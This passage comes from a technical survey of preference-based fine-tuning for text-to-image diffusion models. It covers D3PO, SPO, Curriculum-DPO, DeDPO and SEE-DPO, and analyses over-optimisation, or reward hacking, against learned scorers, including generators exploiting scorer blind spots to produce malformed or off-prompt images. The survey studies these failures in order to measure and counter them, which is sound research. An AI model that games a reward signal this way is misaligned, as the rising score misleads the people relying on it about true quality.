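$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^w_{t-1}\mid x^w_t,c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^w_{t-1}\mid x^w_t,c)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^l_{t-1}\mid x^l_t,c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^l_{t-1}\mid x^l_t,c)}\right)$$

The label applies only to the finished images, so D3PO assumes that every step towards the winner was better than the matching step towards the loser. Yang and colleagues compare this to game-playing programs that give equal credit to every move in a won game. With 20 denoising steps, one comparison yields 20 training examples, but some of them will be wrong. *Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization* describes two images of a cat jumping on a dog. The preferred one has the better layout, but the cat's leg merges into the dog's body, and D3PO would reward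 the steps that drew the leg.

The derivation's second weak point is that Yang and colleagues leave a constant out of their formula for the optimal step. The matching constant in ordinary DPO, $Z(c)$, cancels because both images share a prompt, but this one also depends on the current noisy image. It still cancels at the first step, where both paths start from the same noise. After that the two noisy images differ, so their constants may not cancel.

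The first experiments in "Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model" use automatic labels. In some, the preferred image was the one with the smaller file, or the larger one; in another, it was the one that the LAION aesthetic predictor scored higher. Yang and colleagues then tested each model on the measure used to label its training data. D3PO did nearly as well as methods that train on the reward values, although it used only their order. This is good evidence that D3PO can optimise whatever measure determines its labels, but it doesn't show that the pictures got better.

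The 40,000 human comparisons provide better evidence. Raters compared images from four models on 300 prompts and favoured the D3PO model's image 55.7% of the time, compared with 18.7% for a model trained with reward-weighted examples, 14.7% for the untuned model and 11% for a model fine-tuned on the preferred images alone. These results support D3PO with human labels, but later comparisons often run it with a scorer's labels instead, as Liang and colleagues do with PickScore.

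### SPO and a scorer for noisy images

Liang and colleagues designed step-by-step preference optimisation (SPO) to avoid D3PO's assumption about steps. From one noisy image $x_t$, the model draws four candidates for the next, slightly cleaner image. A scorer picks the best and worst, and the DPO loss compares those two. The method then continues from a randomly chosen candidate and repeats the comparison. Because both compared candidates come from the same $x_t$, the constant that D3PO leaves out cancels exactly. The candidates also share a layout, so they differ mostly in detail.

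Ordinary scorers are trained only on finished images. Liang and colleagues therefore start from PickScore, give it the timestep as an extra input, and train it on Pick-a-Pic pairs after adding the same noise to both images. They keep the original human labels, assuming that noise doesn't change which image is better. That assumption is doubtful when noise hides most of the picture, and SPO skips the noisiest quarter of the timesteps. Including them lowered the tuned SD 1.5's PickScore (multiplied by 100) from 21.43 to 19.77, below the untuned model's 20.53.

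Replacing the adapted scorer with plain PickScore gave 20.28, also below the untuned model's score. Training on PickScore's labels therefore lowered the generator's own PickScore, because the scorer was labelling images unlike those it was trained on. The same could happen, less visibly, when an old scorer labels finished images from a much newer generator.

SPO did better than D3PO when both trained on the same 4,000 prompts and D3PO used pairs labelled by PickScore. On SD 1.5, D3PO reached a PickScore of 20.76, lower than SPO's. That gap is weak evidence that SPO is better, because SPO's scorer is a modified PickScore, but SPO also scored higher on HPS v2, ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor.

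In a study with ten participants and 300 image pairs, people preferred the SPO version of SDXL to the Diffusion-DPO version in 52.8% of comparisons overall and 58.3% for visual appeal, but only 33.7% for fit to the prompt. The remaining comparisons were draws or losses. On GenEval's object checks, SPO scored 55.2%, compared with 59.6% for Diffusion-DPO and 53.4% for untuned SDXL. SPO still scored higher than Diffusion-DPO on PickScore, HPS v2 and ImageReward, even though all three take the prompt as input. PickScore's bias towards attractive images may have carried over into the labels, but comparing candidates with the same layout would also teach the model little about which objects to include.

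Liang and colleagues say that SPO cannot train flow-matching models, whose usual samplers add no randomness and so would produce four identical candidates. The random sampler that Li and colleagues use to derive DPO for flow matching might solve this problem.

### Curriculum-DPO: from easy pairs to hard ones

Croitoru, Hondru and colleagues (2024), in *Curriculum Direct Preference Optimization for Diffusion and Consistency Models*, use a scorer to order the training pairs as well as label them. For two of their three datasets, they generate 500 images per prompt before training and rank them. Pairs of images far apart in the ranking count as easy, since the better image should be obvious, and pairs close together count as hard. Training starts with the easiest of five groups of pairs and adds the others one by one. As written, the algorithm puts images at least 400 places apart in the first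 group and images fewer than 100 places apart in the last, but the experiments used differences in score instead of rank. The images are not regenerated as the model changes, so this method lacks the continuing feedback of the loop.

Croitoru and colleagues say that requiring a minimum gap between winner and loser keeps the model from fitting the scorer's biases. Their printed algorithm sets this minimum to zero, so it admits even pairs that are adjacent in the ranking. A larger minimum would remove labels that depend on tiny, unreliable differences, but it would not remove a consistent bias, which can produce pairs with large gaps. The model would train on those pairs first.

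The team trained a separate model for each of three goals. For fit to the prompt, the reward was the similarity between the prompt and a caption of the image written by LLaVA, a vision-language model. For visual appeal, it was the aesthetic predictor's score, and for general preference, the HPS v2 score. In each case, the team used the same measure to label the training pairs and to evaluate the resulting model.

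Nine people then rated images from 1 to 5, and for SD 1.5 their ratings did not agree with the aesthetic predictor's scores. DDPO in the table is a reinforcement-learning method that maximises the score directly.

| SD 1.5 model trained for looks | Aesthetic predictor, animal prompts | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 5.52 | 3.51 |
| DDPO | 5.82 | 3.45 |
| Plain DPO | 5.71 | 2.91 |
| Curriculum-DPO | 5.82 | 3.66 |

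All three methods raised the predictor's score, but only Curriculum-DPO raised the human rating. Plain DPO lowered it by 0.6 points. DDPO and Curriculum-DPO had almost the same predictor score, so that score could not have predicted which one people would prefer. The study is direct evidence that training on a scorer's labels can raise the score while making images look worse to people. But it is small, and on a second generator, a few-step model derived from SD 1.5, people rated all three tuned versions above the original.

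In *Curriculum-DPO++*, Croitoru, Hondru and colleagues (2026) enlarge the trainable part of the network as the preference pairs get harder. They train small added matrices instead of the full weights, starting in a few layers and then enlarging the matrices and adding layers. On 200 varied prompts, increasing both the matrix size and the number of layers raised the aesthetic score of SD 1.5 from 5.71 to 5.88.

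The gain on HPS v2 was much larger. With animal prompts, the new model scored 33.3 (multiplied by 100), compared with 28.6 for Curriculum-DPO. If HPS v2's multiplier is about 100, that gap means about 99% of people should prefer the new model's image. However, the paper's win rates come from the same three measures that labelled its training pairs, including HPS v2, so a human study would be especially useful.

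The 2026 paper also tests a way to make pairs without a scorer. The winner is an image generated from the full prompt, and the loser is generated from the same prompt with part of its encoding blanked out. The blanked-out share falls from 90% to 10% during training. For SD 1.5 with animal prompts, this raised the HPS v2 score from 27.8 to 28.9 with the original curriculum and to 29.5 with the growing network. These gains are smaller than the gain from training on HPS v2's own labels, but they are easier to trust because HPS v2 was not used in training.

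### DeDPO: correcting labels with a human sample

DeDPO (debiased DPO) aims to correct the systematic difference between synthetic labels and human ones. Pham and colleagues consider a case in which people have labelled only a small share of the pairs. They label the rest mainly with Qwen2.5-VL, a general vision-language model, and also try CLIP and the generator's own implicit reward. They avoid scorers such as PickScore because training one takes a large set of human preferences.

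Let $\ell(z)$ be the DPO loss on a pair with label $z$, where $z$ is the human label and $\hat z$ the synthetic one. The corrected loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{DeDPO}} = \mathbb E_{\text{all pairs}}\big[\ell(\hat z)\big] + \mathbb E_{\text{human-labelled pairs}}\big[\ell(z)-\ell(\hat z)\big]$$

The first term treats every synthetic label as correct. The second uses the pairs with both human and synthetic labels to estimate how much this shifts the loss, and corrects for it. If the human-labelled pairs are a random sample of all the pairs, the two synthetic terms cancel on average, leaving the loss that would result if humans had labelled every pair.

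The loss is linear in the label, so the correction can be made by changing the labels of the human-labelled pairs. If $N$ is the total number of pairs and $n$ the number with human labels, the new label is $\hat z + (N/n)(z-\hat z)$. In the main experiment, people labelled 1,250 of 5,000 pairs, so $N/n$ is 4. The label stays the same where the synthetic label $\hat z$ and the human label $z$ agree. Where the synthetic label is 0 and the human label is 1, the new label is 4, and in the opposite case it is −3. These labels compensate for similar errors in the pairs that people did not label. However, the ordinary loss on a pair levels off as the model learns it, whereas the loss with a label of 4 keeps falling without limit. A model that memorised the pairs where the labels disagree could therefore keep moving away from the reference model.

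The table gives PickScore, multiplied by 100, after training on 5,000 pairs from the dataset introduced in *Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024).

| Training labels | SD 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 22.57 |
| 1,250 human, 3,750 Qwen, uncorrected | 21.71 | 22.61 |
| 1,250 human, 3,750 Qwen, DeDPO | 21.91 | 22.83 |
| 1,250 human, 3,750 CLIP, DeDPO | 21.90 | 22.57 |
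| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 22.84 |

On SD 1.5, adding pairs with uncorrected Qwen labels gave slightly worse results than leaving those pairs out. With the correction, results on both models matched those from training with human labels on every pair.

The CLIP row fits the explanation on SDXL but not on SD 1.5. CLIP's labels matched human preferences on only about half of the pairs, which is no better than guessing, while Qwen's matched on about 80%. On SDXL, CLIP's labels added nothing and Qwen's added a good deal. On SD 1.5, CLIP's labels helped as much as Qwen's. Much of the gain there must therefore come from something other than label accuracy. The enlarged labels may simply make training stronger.

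DeDPO also corrects towards the judgements of the people who supplied the labels, including any biases they have. Pham and colleagues found that, when Qwen and people disagreed, Qwen followed requested art styles more closely, while people often overlooked missing details if the image looked realistic. Describing these differences as Qwen's bias assumes that the people were right.

### Does DPO need a reward model?

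*Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* describes DPO as aligning a model without reward training, and the 2025 survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* lists avoiding a misspecified reward model among D3PO's advantages. Both descriptions are true of the loss, which contains only the tuned model, the reference model and a label, but not of the whole method when the label comes from PickScore or HPS v2, which are reward models trained earlier.

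If the training loop draws each winner at random with the probability that the scorer predicts, and there are enough varied pairs, DPO has the same ideal solution as directly maximising that scorer's reward with a KL penalty. In practice, the usual loop always picks the higher-scoring image as the winner, so a predicted 55% chance of winning becomes a certainty. Such labels can push the model further towards images the scorer rates highly than the scorer's predictions justify.

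The methods differ in how independently their developers checked the results:

| Method | Source of labels | Automatic evaluation | Overlap | Human study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3PO, automatic labels | File size or aesthetic predictor | Same measure | Complete | None |
| D3PO, human labels for prompt fit | 16 people | CLIP, BLIP, ImageReward | None | 300 prompts, five raters |
| SPO | Modified PickScore | PickScore, HPS v2, ImageReward, aesthetic predictor, GenEval | PickScore | 300 pairs, ten people |
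| Curriculum-DPO | Caption similarity, aesthetic predictor or HPS v2 | Same measure | Complete | Nine people |
| Curriculum-DPO++ | Same three measures | Same three measures | Complete | None in the main paper |
| DeDPO | People plus Qwen2.5-VL | PickScore, HPS v2, aesthetic predictor, Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | None |

A scorer makes errors, but it can label images for any prompt, including images the model has just generated. Using a scorer can also save a lot of computation. SPO used about 234 GPU-hours on SDXL, including training its scorer, compared with 4,800 for Diffusion-DPO. However, the errors can grow from round to round, because a model that has learned to exploit an error generates the next round's candidates. Shekhar and colleagues report that both D3PO and SPO are prone to reward hacking in long training runs.

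## Over-optimisation against a scorer

The failures that Shekhar and colleagues saw in long training runs are examples of Goodhart's law. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) quotes the law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A scorer starts as a measure of which images people prefer, but becomes a target once training favours whatever scores well.

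*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) counts training as over-optimisation only if the score rises while true quality falls. Some researchers also count runs in which quality merely levels off. The distinction matters because random error in a scorer can explain disappointing gains but not, on its own, a fall. Suppose an image's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves. Gao and colleagues show that the expected gain in quality is then a fixed fraction of the gain in score:

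$$\frac{\text{Var(quality)}}{\text{Var(quality)}+\text{Var(error)}}$$

If quality and the scorer's error vary equally, half of any gain in score is a gain in quality, so quality keeps rising however high the score goes. Quality falls only if the errors are of a different kind, such as errors that grow as images become less like those the scorer was trained on.

### The rise and fall in language models

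To measure over-optimisation, researchers need to know true quality throughout training, and human labels are too expensive for that. Gao and colleagues replaced human labellers with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as true quality. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller models and tracked both scores. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell.

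They tried two ways of optimising. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. True quality, measured from its starting value, followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

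The constants $a$ and $b$ are fitted separately for each method. Under the first formula, quality peaks at $d = a/(2b)$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Under the second, it returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times the peak distance, so the decline is more gradual. The best-of-$n$ formula came from tests with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it also predicted the results for up to 60,000.

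Larger reward models and more preference data both raised the peak quality. A larger language model gained less from training but did not over-optimise more, and its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

The constants can't be carried over to images because they depend on the reward model and its data. Even within this study, KL divergence can't be compared directly between the two methods, since reinforcement learning used far more of it to get the same effect. The shape of the curve may carry over, and there is good evidence for the rising part. When Kirstain and colleagues used PickScore to pick the best of 100 images, people clearly preferred the selected images to random ones, so some optimisation towards a high score does improve images. Whether training reaches the falling part depends on what it optimises and how strongly.

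### The argument in four premises

The case that optimising against a scorer will make images worse runs as follows:

1. The scorer gives some bad images high scores, especially images unlike those it learned from.
2. Training moves the generator towards those images.
3. The pressure is strong enough for the resulting damage to outweigh the real improvements.
4. The penalty for leaving the reference model does not stop this in time.

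If all four hold, the score rises while quality falls. How far they hold depends on how the scorer enters training.

| Premise | Offline human-labelled DPO | Scorer-labelled DPO | Direct reward maximisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer overrates some bad images | No scorer in training, but the implicit reward can err too | Holds | Holds |
| Training moves towards them | Only through shared tastes or the choice of settings | Holds, through the labels | Holds, directly |
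| Pressure is strong enough | Not in runs of the usual length, on present evidence | Holds in some runs | Holds in some long runs |
| Penalty does not stop it | Seems to hold in longer runs | Holds in some runs | Depends on the penalty and the length of the run |

### Malformed objects that scorers miss

The colour, beauty and demographic biases described earlier support the first premise. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, report a more basic fault. They collected 202 pairs of generated images. The two images in each pair shared a prompt, but only one had a visible malformation. They checked which image each scorer rated higher, counting a tie as half right.

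| Scorer | Right | Tied | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS v2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

Grounding DINO is an object detector, used here to check that the requested objects are present. ORM and UnifiedReward are fine-tuned vision-language models. ORM checks whether the image matches the prompt, and UnifiedReward rates prompt match and image quality together.

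HPS v2's 53% is within sampling error of guessing. The aesthetic predictor did worse than guessing, by slightly more than chance would easily explain, so it may favour malformed images, perhaps because they tend to be busier or more striking. Grounding DINO and ORM scored most pairs as ties, which makes sense because a bent tennis racket is still recognisable as a tennis racket. The test did not include PickScore.

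ArtifactReward is Hong and colleagues' own remedy. It asks the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts, and takes the probability of "no" as the score:

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}}}$$

The method changes only the wording of the question and leaves the model's weights alone. Starting from a one-line question, an automatic procedure finds images that the model misjudges, uses a language model to suggest better wording, and keeps the versions that work best. About 200 labelled images are enough. The final question includes instructions to look for irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and to ignore deliberate surrealism. If any of the labelled images also appear in the 202 test pairs, the 80% is somewhat inflated.

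### Training against HPS v2

A scorer's blind spot does harm only if training exploits it. Hong and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Janus-Pro against HPS v2, Grounding DINO, ORM, and a combination of HPS v2 and Grounding DINO. Janus-Pro generates an image as a series of tokens, much like a language model generating text, rather than by diffusion. The way it changed in training may therefore be partly specific to that model, but the results for the 202 pairs concern the scorers and should apply with any generator.

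Each reward mostly improved the measures most similar to it. Training on HPS v2 raised the HPS v2 and aesthetic scores but lowered the measures of fit to the prompt. The pictures became vivid and oversaturated, and objects were more often wrong or in the wrong place. The scores in this run began to collapse after about 1,200 of a planned 3,000 steps. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM did the opposite, producing simple pictures of the requested objects that scored lower for looks. No reward consistently raised PickScore. Combining HPS v2 with Grounding DINO gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the colours remained too strong.

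Malformed objects appeared under every reward. The sample images include distorted rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. Hong and colleagues describe this as the model exploiting a loophole, but their evidence is equally consistent with the rewards failing to remove malformations without adding any. ArtifactReward scores showed no meaningful rise during training.

Scores from WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o rates the images, help separate the two. The table gives results for both sizes of Janus-Pro.

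| Model | Fit to prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, untuned | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
| 1B, HPS v2 | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 |
| 1B, HPS v2 and ArtifactReward | 0.300 | 0.576 | 0.547 |
| 7B, untuned | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| 7B, HPS v2 | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| 7B, HPS v2 and ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |

Training against HPS v2 improved everything for the smaller model, including realism. For the larger model, it raised aesthetics but lowered realism and fit to the prompt, which is much closer to over-optimisation in the strict sense. A plausible reason is that the smaller model started so far below the quality HPS v2 can detect that most ways of raising the score were real improvements, while the larger model had fewer such improvements left to make. Gao and colleagues also found that a larger language model had less to gain from a given reward model.

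Adding ArtifactReward raised GPT-4o's realism ratings by 0.12 for the smaller model and 0.19 for the larger, and somewhat reduced aesthetics. These ratings are better evidence than a rise in ArtifactReward's own score would be, but there was no human study. ArtifactReward is also now an optimisation target, and it is wrong about one pair in five, so a model trained for longer might exploit its errors.

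### Unrequested people and a drift to anime

Direct reward maximisation has produced stranger errors in a diffusion-type model. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a scorer, DiNa-LRM, from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a flow-matching generator. It scores the generator's compressed images without decoding them into pixels, and was trained on about 800,000 comparisons from HPSv3's dataset. The team then used reinforcement learning to train the same generator to maximise DiNa-LRM's score, keeping PickScore out of training as an independent check.

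PickScore and the training reward rose together at first. Later, PickScore levelled off or fell, while the reward fluctuated or stopped rising. By step 780, the generator was adding people to scenes whose prompts did not mention any, and drifting towards anime when the prompt did not specify a style. The team noticed that DiNa-LRM tended to score images with people higher, which would explain the added people.

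Adding a person the prompt didn't ask for is plainly an error. The drift to anime is harder to classify, because no single anime picture contradicts a prompt that doesn't specify a style. The loss is one of variety, which is visible only across many pictures. A scorer that rates one image at a time cannot detect it, so even one that rates every image correctly could lead a generator to make the same kind of picture every time.

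Each step scored 18 images for each of 32 prompts, so the generator had received about 449,000 scores by step 780. In a separate experiment, the team followed the gradient of DiNa-LRM's score for 150 steps and found no obvious over-optimisation. Whether the scorer is safe therefore seems to depend on how long training continues, as the third premise implies. PickScore is an imperfect check. If it also gave higher scores to images of people or illustrations, as DiNa-LRM does, it would not fall as these became more common, so the damage may have begun before PickScore fell.

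### Scorer-labelled DPO in long runs

In scorer-labelled DPO, the generator is trained only on which image won, not on the score. Shekhar and colleagues tested whether that is enough to cause over-optimisation. They trained SD 1.5 with D3PO and SPO on 4,000 prompts. PickScore labelled the pairs for D3PO, and SPO's adapted version of PickScore labelled the denoising steps for SPO. They also ran Diffusion-DPO on about 800,000 human-labelled examples from Pick-a-Pic.

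In the first two methods, the reward dropped steeply early in training and then climbed quickly, but the images got worse throughout. With D3PO, the reward kept rising while the images became repetitive and noisy, which is over-optimisation in the strict sense. With SPO, the scorer gave the deteriorating images low scores, and training never recovered. Shekhar and colleagues treat both failures as overfitting, but SPO's low scores were accurate, so its failure is not evidence for the first premise.

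Diffusion-DPO showed no such early failure. Shekhar and colleagues credit its much larger dataset. Its labels could explain the difference equally well, because they came from people rather than from a scorer with exploitable errors. Another possible explanation is that Diffusion-DPO trained on a fixed set of images, whereas the other two trained on their own output, so any flaw could carry into the next round. The experiment changes all three factors at once. Running Diffusion-DPO on the same 800,000 examples with PickScore's labels would separate the effect of dataset size from that of the labels.

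It is also unclear which score D3PO was trained to raise. The text names PickScore as the labeller, yet the trained D3PO model has the lowest PickScore of all the models tested and the highest aesthetic score. One of the published training curves also shows the aesthetic score. If D3PO was trained on the aesthetic score, the results make more sense and the case for over-optimisation is stronger, because PickScore would then be an independent measure that fell behind.

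### What a KL penalty can and cannot stop

All three methods penalise the tuned model for moving away from the reference model, but how much this helps depends on the size of the scorer's errors. Suppose a scorer overrates a certain kind of broken image by 5 points, and the reference model makes such an image once in a million attempts. The optimal tuned model multiplies the odds of a broken image by $e^{5/\beta}$. At $\beta = 1$ this is a factor of 148, and broken images remain very rare. At $\beta = 0.2$ it is a factor of about 70 billion, and nearly every image is broken. A penalty that is strong enough for an error of one size can fail against a larger one, and nobody knows in advance how large the worst error is.

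Gao and colleagues found that, in their reinforcement-learning runs, penalising distance from the starting model had the same effect on true quality as stopping early. The penalty made the model settle at a shorter distance, but true quality at any given distance was the same with or without it. The penalty did raise the reward model's score at a given distance, which widened the gap between apparent and true quality. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. If it holds for images, the penalty helps only by stopping the model before true quality peaks.

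### The entropy term in SEE-DPO

Shekhar and colleagues argue that the penalty has a further weakness in diffusion models. The pretrained model's images for a prompt are not very varied to begin with, and staying close to it preserves that narrowness. Their method, SEE-DPO, adds a reward for entropy, a measure of how widely a distribution spreads its probability. Write $\pi$ for the tuned model's probabilities at one denoising step and $Q$ for the expected reward from that step. The new objective is

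$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb E_\pi[Q] - \beta\Big(D_{\text{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}] + \gamma\sum \pi\log\pi\Big)$$

The last sum is minus the entropy, so subtracting it rewards a wider spread, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly. Both penalties contain $\pi\log\pi$, which allows them to be merged:

$$\pi\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} + \gamma\,\pi\log\pi = (1+\gamma)\,\pi\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1/(1+\gamma)}}$$

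This is a penalty of strength $\beta(1+\gamma)$ for leaving a flattened version of the reference model. With $\gamma = 3$, an outcome that the reference model makes 10,000 times as likely as another is only 10 times as likely in the flattened version. Repeating the DPO derivation with the new penalty gives the loss

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[(1+\gamma)\log\frac{\pi^w}{\pi^l} - \log\frac{\pi^w_{\text{ref}}}{\pi^l_{\text{ref}}}\right]\right)$$

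where $w$ and $l$ mark the winner's step and the loser's. At $\gamma = 0$ it is the ordinary loss.

The algebra is correct, but variety explains the benefit poorly in diffusion models. Each denoising step samples from a Gaussian. The noise schedule fixes its variance and the network sets only its mean, so training cannot raise the step's entropy. The benefit has to come from something else in the altered loss, and the most obvious change is that the reference model has less weight.

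That has an odd consequence when denoising errors stand in for probabilities. In the worked example from earlier, the reference model's errors were 0.1002 for the winner and 0.1201 for the loser, and the tuned model's were 0.1000 and 0.1203. The winner is simply an easier picture to denoise. Ordinary Diffusion-DPO cancels that difference by subtracting the reference model's errors, and with an effective $\beta$ of 2,500 the argument of the sigmoid is 1.0. With $\gamma = 3$ the argument becomes

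$$-2{,}500\,\big[4\,(0.1000-0.1203) - (0.1002-0.1201)\big] \approx 153$$

and the pair contributes practically nothing to training. A pair whose winner was the harder picture by the same margin would get full weight and keep it. On these figures, the formula as printed selects pairs largely by how hard their images are to denoise, which has little to do with variety.

### SEE-DPO's scores and human ratings

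The table gives results on 500 Pick-a-Pic prompts, averaged over five seeds, with PickScore and HPS v2 multiplied by 100. The last column gives the structural similarity (SSIM) between images for the same prompt, where lower values mean more variety. Untuned SD 1.5 has an SSIM of 0.210.

| Method | PickScore | HPS v2 | Aesthetic | ImageReward | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3PO | 20.31 | 22.7 | 5.05 | −0.21 | 0.419 |
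| D3PO with entropy term | 20.59 | 24.7 | 4.85 | 0.00 | 0.318 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 20.79 | 26.2 | 4.71 | 0.14 | 0.241 |
| Diffusion-DPO with entropy term | 21.01 | 27.3 | 4.72 | 0.33 | 0.206 |
| SPO | 20.92 | 26.6 | 4.70 | 0.19 | 0.167 |
| SPO with entropy term | 21.30 | 28.3 | 4.68 | 0.59 | 0.158 |

The entropy term raised PickScore, HPS v2 and ImageReward for all three methods. The aesthetic score fell for D3PO and barely changed for the others. Variety was measured by SSIM, which is lower when images are less alike. Without the entropy term, D3PO's images were much less varied than the untuned model's, and adding the term restored about half of the lost variety. Diffusion-DPO had lost only a little variety, and SPO's images were already more varied than the untuned model's. However, noise and distortion also lower SSIM, so a low value is not always an improvement.

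The entropy term appears to have slowed the damage to D3PO but not prevented it. In *Linear-DPO*, Li and colleagues measured HPS v2 scores of 26.8 for untuned SD 1.5 and 27.2 for Diffusion-DPO. Their Diffusion-DPO score is a point higher than the one in the table, so their settings probably give higher scores in general. Even allowing for that, D3PO with the entropy term scores about a point below the untuned model.

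The comparison also favours the new method slightly, because Shekhar and colleagues tuned $\gamma$ and $\beta$ for their own versions but left the baselines at default settings.

Ten people then judged images for 300 prompts on visual appeal, fit to the prompt, general preference and variety. To judge variety, they saw four images that a model had made for the same prompt from different starting noise. The entropy term improved the ratings for variety by at least 6%. Ratings for the other qualities also rose, though only slightly for fit to the prompt. For SPO, people saw more variety even though scores on two of the pixel-based measures had barely improved. Shekhar and colleagues conclude that the field needs a measure of variety that agrees better with human judgement. The study supports the claim that the entropy term improves images, but it compared finished models, so it could not show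 when in training over-optimisation began.

### Over-optimisation without a scorer

Results for language models suggest that offline DPO on human labels can also over-optimise, even though it has no scorer to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related losses at seven values of $\beta$. GPT-4 compared the summaries with those in the dataset. As the models moved further from the reference model, their win rate rose and then fell. With a loose constraint (a low $\beta$), most runs did best within the first quarter of a single pass through the data and then got worse.

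The formula that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well. The results are therefore good evidence that win rates rise and then fall as $d$ grows, but weak evidence for any particular curve.

Without a scorer, training over-optimises the implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues argue that the decline occurs because the pairs provide very little information about outputs outside them, so many different models, including some bad ones, fit the labels equally well. Image pairs have the same limitation. Rafailov and colleagues also found that accuracy at classifying pairs by implicit reward was almost unrelated to the quality of the summaries. Kang and colleagues found what looks like the same mismatch in a released Diffusion-DPO model, which ranked unseen pairs no better than chance despite its high scorer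 win rates.

The penalty is also weaker than it looks. For a pair with a definite winner, the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so training keeps pushing the model away from the reference even after it ranks every training pair correctly. IPO, one of the other two losses, sets a fixed target margin and penalises overshooting it. Models trained with IPO stayed closer to the reference model and over-optimised less.

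Two further results may matter for images. The smallest model relied most on length, a simple feature that tends to go with preferred summaries, and all the models relied on it more when they were kept close to the reference model. In images, the corresponding features might be colour and contrast, which a model can easily change without learning anything about content. If so, a model can stay close to the reference model and still learn the wrong thing. The second result is that, as DPO lowered the probability of preferred answers (a known side effect), quality at first improved, and it declined only after the probability had fallen a long way. Some reduction therefore seems harmless or even necessary.

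Diffusion-DPO on SD 1.5 usually passes through its data more than twice without obvious harm, so the quarter-pass timing does not transfer to it. Performance does rise and then fall in longer runs, such as the one by Fu and colleagues with twice the usual number of updates. PickScore and HPS v2 scores reflected at least some of that decline, which is the practical advantage of keeping scorers out of training. There is little sign that offline DPO on human-labelled data reaches this decline in runs of the usual length.

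### Choosing settings by PickScore

A scorer can still influence offline DPO when researchers use it to decide which version of a model to keep. Li and colleagues did this at several points in developing *Linear-DPO*. They compared four ways of weighting the pairs, several values for the lowest weight, five rates of updating the reference model and five values of $\beta$, and reported the PickScore for each. For Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, they chose $\beta$ using HPSv3. They also evaluated the best-performing checkpoint of each run, but did not say how they identified it.

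Using PickScore to choose between five values of $\beta$ applies much weaker optimisation pressure than training against it. All five models learned from human labels, and the choice can exploit PickScore's errors only if some of them already make more of the images that PickScore overrates. Reinforcement learning or DPO on scorer-labelled pairs can push the generator towards overrated images at every update, including images that no human-labelled run would have produced.

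The size of the effect is hard to judge, but the figures for SD 1.5 give some idea. PickScore, multiplied by 100, was 21.32 at a $\beta$ of 100, 21.64 at 250, 21.41 at 500, 21.57 at 1,000 and 21.43 at 2,000. There is no smooth trend, so much of the variation may be chance. If the differences are pure chance, picking the highest of the five scores makes the winner look about 0.15 better than it is, compared with a gap of 0.58 between Linear-DPO and Diffusion-DPO on the same prompts. The team tested $\beta$ on subsets of the data and then trained the final model on all of it, so a real tendency to score well on PickScore would carry over to the final model, but a lucky result in the small runs would not.

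The choice of checkpoint is a greater concern, because the reported results come from the selected model and include any luck that helped it get selected. The team also chose $\beta$ on prompts from the same Pick-a-Pic test split that it used for the main comparison. Choosing settings on separate prompts would remove the effect of luck, but would still favour models that produce images that PickScore rates highly. Avoiding that bias would require choosing settings using human votes or a scorer that isn't used in the final evaluation.

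## How well the countermeasures work

Most tests of countermeasures against over-optimisation use direct reward maximisation, so it is uncertain how far their results apply to DPO. The results are also easy to misread, because a countermeasure that merely slows training will give cleaner images after a fixed number of updates, when the model has gained less reward. A countermeasure is useful only if it gives better images at the same reward.

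### The penalty for leaving the reference model

Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, compared direct reward maximisation with and without a KL penalty. Runs with the penalty gained reward more slowly, but once they reached about the same reward as runs without it, their images had similar faults. Models trained on preference scorers kept returning to the same styles and colours, and models trained on rule-based rewards such as GenEval left out backgrounds. The penalty therefore seems mainly to delay these faults. The paper gives no measurements for this comparison, so it depends on the researchers' reading of their sample images.

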